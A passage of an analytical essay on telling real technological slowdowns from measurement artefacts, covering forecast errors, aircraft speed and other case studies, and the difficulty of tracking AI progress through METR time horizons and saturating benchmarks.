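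Suppose cost actually falls only 50-fold, leaving transistors three times as expensive as forecast. The miss is 1.09 in logarithms, about 1.2 times the typical error, and chance alone would produce a miss at least that bad on the slow side roughly one time in ten. If good and bad years also cluster as strongly as Farmer and Lafond found, the deviation would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if cost fell less than about 14-fold. The yearly pace could therefore drop almost by half for a decade without anyone being able to prove that the trend had changed.

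The formula comes from technologies that were getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out the 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. So their results are a good guide to normal fluctuations, but not to how often progress stops altogether.

Comparing progress with production doesn't help explain a slowdown, even though weak demand could cause one under Wright's law, which says that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts from Wright's law usually miss in the same direction as forecasts from time alone, and by a similar amount, so the two are too closely related for one to explain the other's failures.

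### Evidence about the cause

Once a slowdown has been confirmed, it helps to check how much effort is going into the technology. If people have lost interest, research spending and staff will fall along with the results. If effort keeps rising while results stay flat, lack of interest is not the reason. This doesn't prove a human limit, though, because physical limits or a shortage of ideas would also make people work harder for less.

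A growing queue for human review suggests a human-limited slowdown rather than an ordinary plateau. If machines produce 100 changes to a program each day and people can review only 60, the queue grows by 40 a day. At an ordinary plateau, reviewers would run short of improvements to review. Queues can be hard to see because people stop submitting work that nobody will read, or reviewers approve it with a glance. Waiting times and approvals without comments can reveal a backlog that a count of waiting changes would miss.

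Each technology has its own physical limits, and there is no reason to expect batteries, drugs and crop yields to reach theirs in the same decade. If unrelated fields slow together, a common cause is more likely. The cause may be human, such as a shortage of trained researchers, but it could also be a shortage of a shared input like energy, as in the 1973 oil crisis.

A better technology that exists but that people don't use is strong evidence against a purely physical limit. The lack of a successor is harder to interpret, because a better technology may be impossible or people may not have found it.

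The most convincing evidence comes from expanding or automating the step that people do. If a company doubles its reviewers, or lets software do the reviewing, and then releases twice as much, reviewing was probably the limit, especially if similar companies that changed nothing saw no increase. If output stays the same, the limit is elsewhere, possibly at another step that people do.

### Aircraft speed and four other cases

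Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster more than sixty years ago. The Douglas DC-3 cruised at around 200 miles an hour in the 1930s, and the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 at nearly 600. At that pace, airliners would have flown at 1,800 miles an hour by about 1980. Instead, the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, is no faster than the 707.

Physics explains much of this. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so going faster takes far more fuel. But there was a successor, Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, using several times as much fuel per person as a jumbo jet. Only British Airways and Air France flew it commercially, with a total of 14 aircraft. Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise.

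Airlines also turned down a smaller increase in speed that the ban on supersonic flight over land did not affect. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, 15% to 20% faster than other airliners. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped it the next year and developed the 787. Physics makes faster flight burn more fuel, and most people did not think the extra speed was worth the cost. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. If supersonic airliners then become common, the ban was a larger obstacle than the Sonic Cruiser's failure suggests.

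The table applies the same checks to aircraft and to four trends from earlier sections.

| Trend | Did effort rise while results did not? | Queue before a human step? | Did many fields or places slow together? | Was a successor available? | Did relief restore the pace? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed | No, governments and airlines gave up on it | No | No, fuel efficiency kept improving | Yes, Concorde | Too early to say | Physics made speed costly and people declined to pay |
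| Moore's law | Partly, 18 times the research for the same growth rate | None known | Partly, processor clock speeds stalled around 2005 | Partly, stacked and specialised chips | Unclear, since engineers have long automated design work | Mostly harder technical problems |
| World population | No, people chose smaller families | No | Yes, in most countries | Does not apply | Payments to parents have had little effect | Human choice |
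| Nuclear power | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in licensing and construction | No, countries differed widely | Yes, cheaper standard designs | Partly, costs fell in South Korea | Rules, costs and weak demand |
| AI-written software | Yes, 17 times the lines and 1.3 times the releases | Yes, reviewers had twice as many changes | Yes, at several companies | Yes, automated review | Yes, for merged code at one company | People's capacity to review |

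The best evidence of a human limit comes from AI-written software, largely because programmers' tools record how much code is waiting to be merged. This evidence is narrow, because merging more code doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. A human limit also doesn't always create a queue. In the case of population growth, people were not waiting to have more children than they could manage, so a search for a backlog would have found nothing.

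### AI capabilities and the ceilings of tests

AI is the hardest case to judge, because researchers can observe its progress only through tests. METR estimates each AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

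Epoch's capability index shows a similar trend on a different scale, rising by about 16 points a year. By a rule of thumb in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success, so 16 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.75 months. A straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential in METR's horizons can therefore describe the same progress, and the shape of either curve alone is weak evidence about whether AI is slowing.

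Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already passed its midpoint. It had a much smaller error than METR's exponential, but they admit that the comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, a measure dominated by a few long horizons, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

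That S-curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. METR put the best models of mid-2025 at between one and a half and two hours, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. Lee reports that METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also tried a model with two components, the basic ability of language models and their newer ability to reason step by step. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then levelled off. They presented it as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and said another breakthrough could keep growth going. This makes the forecast hard to refute, since its defenders could attribute any further progress to a breakthrough. But it also means that a sceptic of continued growth needs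 to show that no new component is on the way.

Later results do not show a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

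Scores on a single test, by contrast, always level off. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores on several well-known tests. The best fits for MMLU, a broad exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, are logistic curves with ceilings of 94% and 92%. Each fit uses only seven or eight data points, and another type of S-curve fits almost equally well. For HumanEval, a programming test, the fitted ceiling is 104%, which is above the maximum possible score.

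Test scores can level off because they can't exceed 100%, and faulty questions can lower the highest score a good system gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A chart of the best scores on this tier will be nearly flat from now on, even if the next models are far better at mathematics.

Epoch's index partly avoids this because it combines many tests, so harder ones can still measure progress when AI models score near the maximum on easier ones. But people have to write the harder tests and check the answers. If they fall behind, measured progress will slow even if the technology hasn't.

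METR had the same difficulty with Opus 4.6. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the collection. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. A test that has become too easy can therefore make progress look faster or slower, depending on how researchers handle the missing upper limit.

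The time scale is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability had risen at a constant rate, the horizon would have risen quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth, but their result means that a short bend in the trend is weak evidence of a real slowdown.

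Researchers can check for a test ceiling by giving the same systems harder tasks. METR did this in its November update, and the exponential trend continued on tasks that a program could score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results where success required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

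Another option is to measure cost instead of success or failure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, by a very uncertain estimate, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure has no maximum score, but the contest could still run out of easy gains. Contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

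METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides direct evidence of acceleration inside one company. It drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), researchers estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the increase. Naam, however, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Under either explanation, Anthropic's progress had not reached a plateau.

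Naam argues that all such charts overstate what AI can do in real work. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google, whereas the benchmark trend implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also says the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's data suggest faster progress at a 50% success rate than at 80%. The company reported in November that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. On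 the same assumption, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates extrapolate a long way from two pairs of numbers, but the difference between them could explain why Naam sees slow progress in a year when OpenAI's agents came to complete at least twice the share of these tasks.

The 80% figure may be more relevant to a human limit. An agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task can save a lot of work, but someone or something still has to find out which attempts failed. If reliability on short tasks stays nearly the same while agents attempt more and more long tasks, the amount of checking will grow quickly. OpenAI could test whether people are the limit by recording how many finished experiments wait for a researcher's decision and whether its models improve faster when automated checks shorten the wait.
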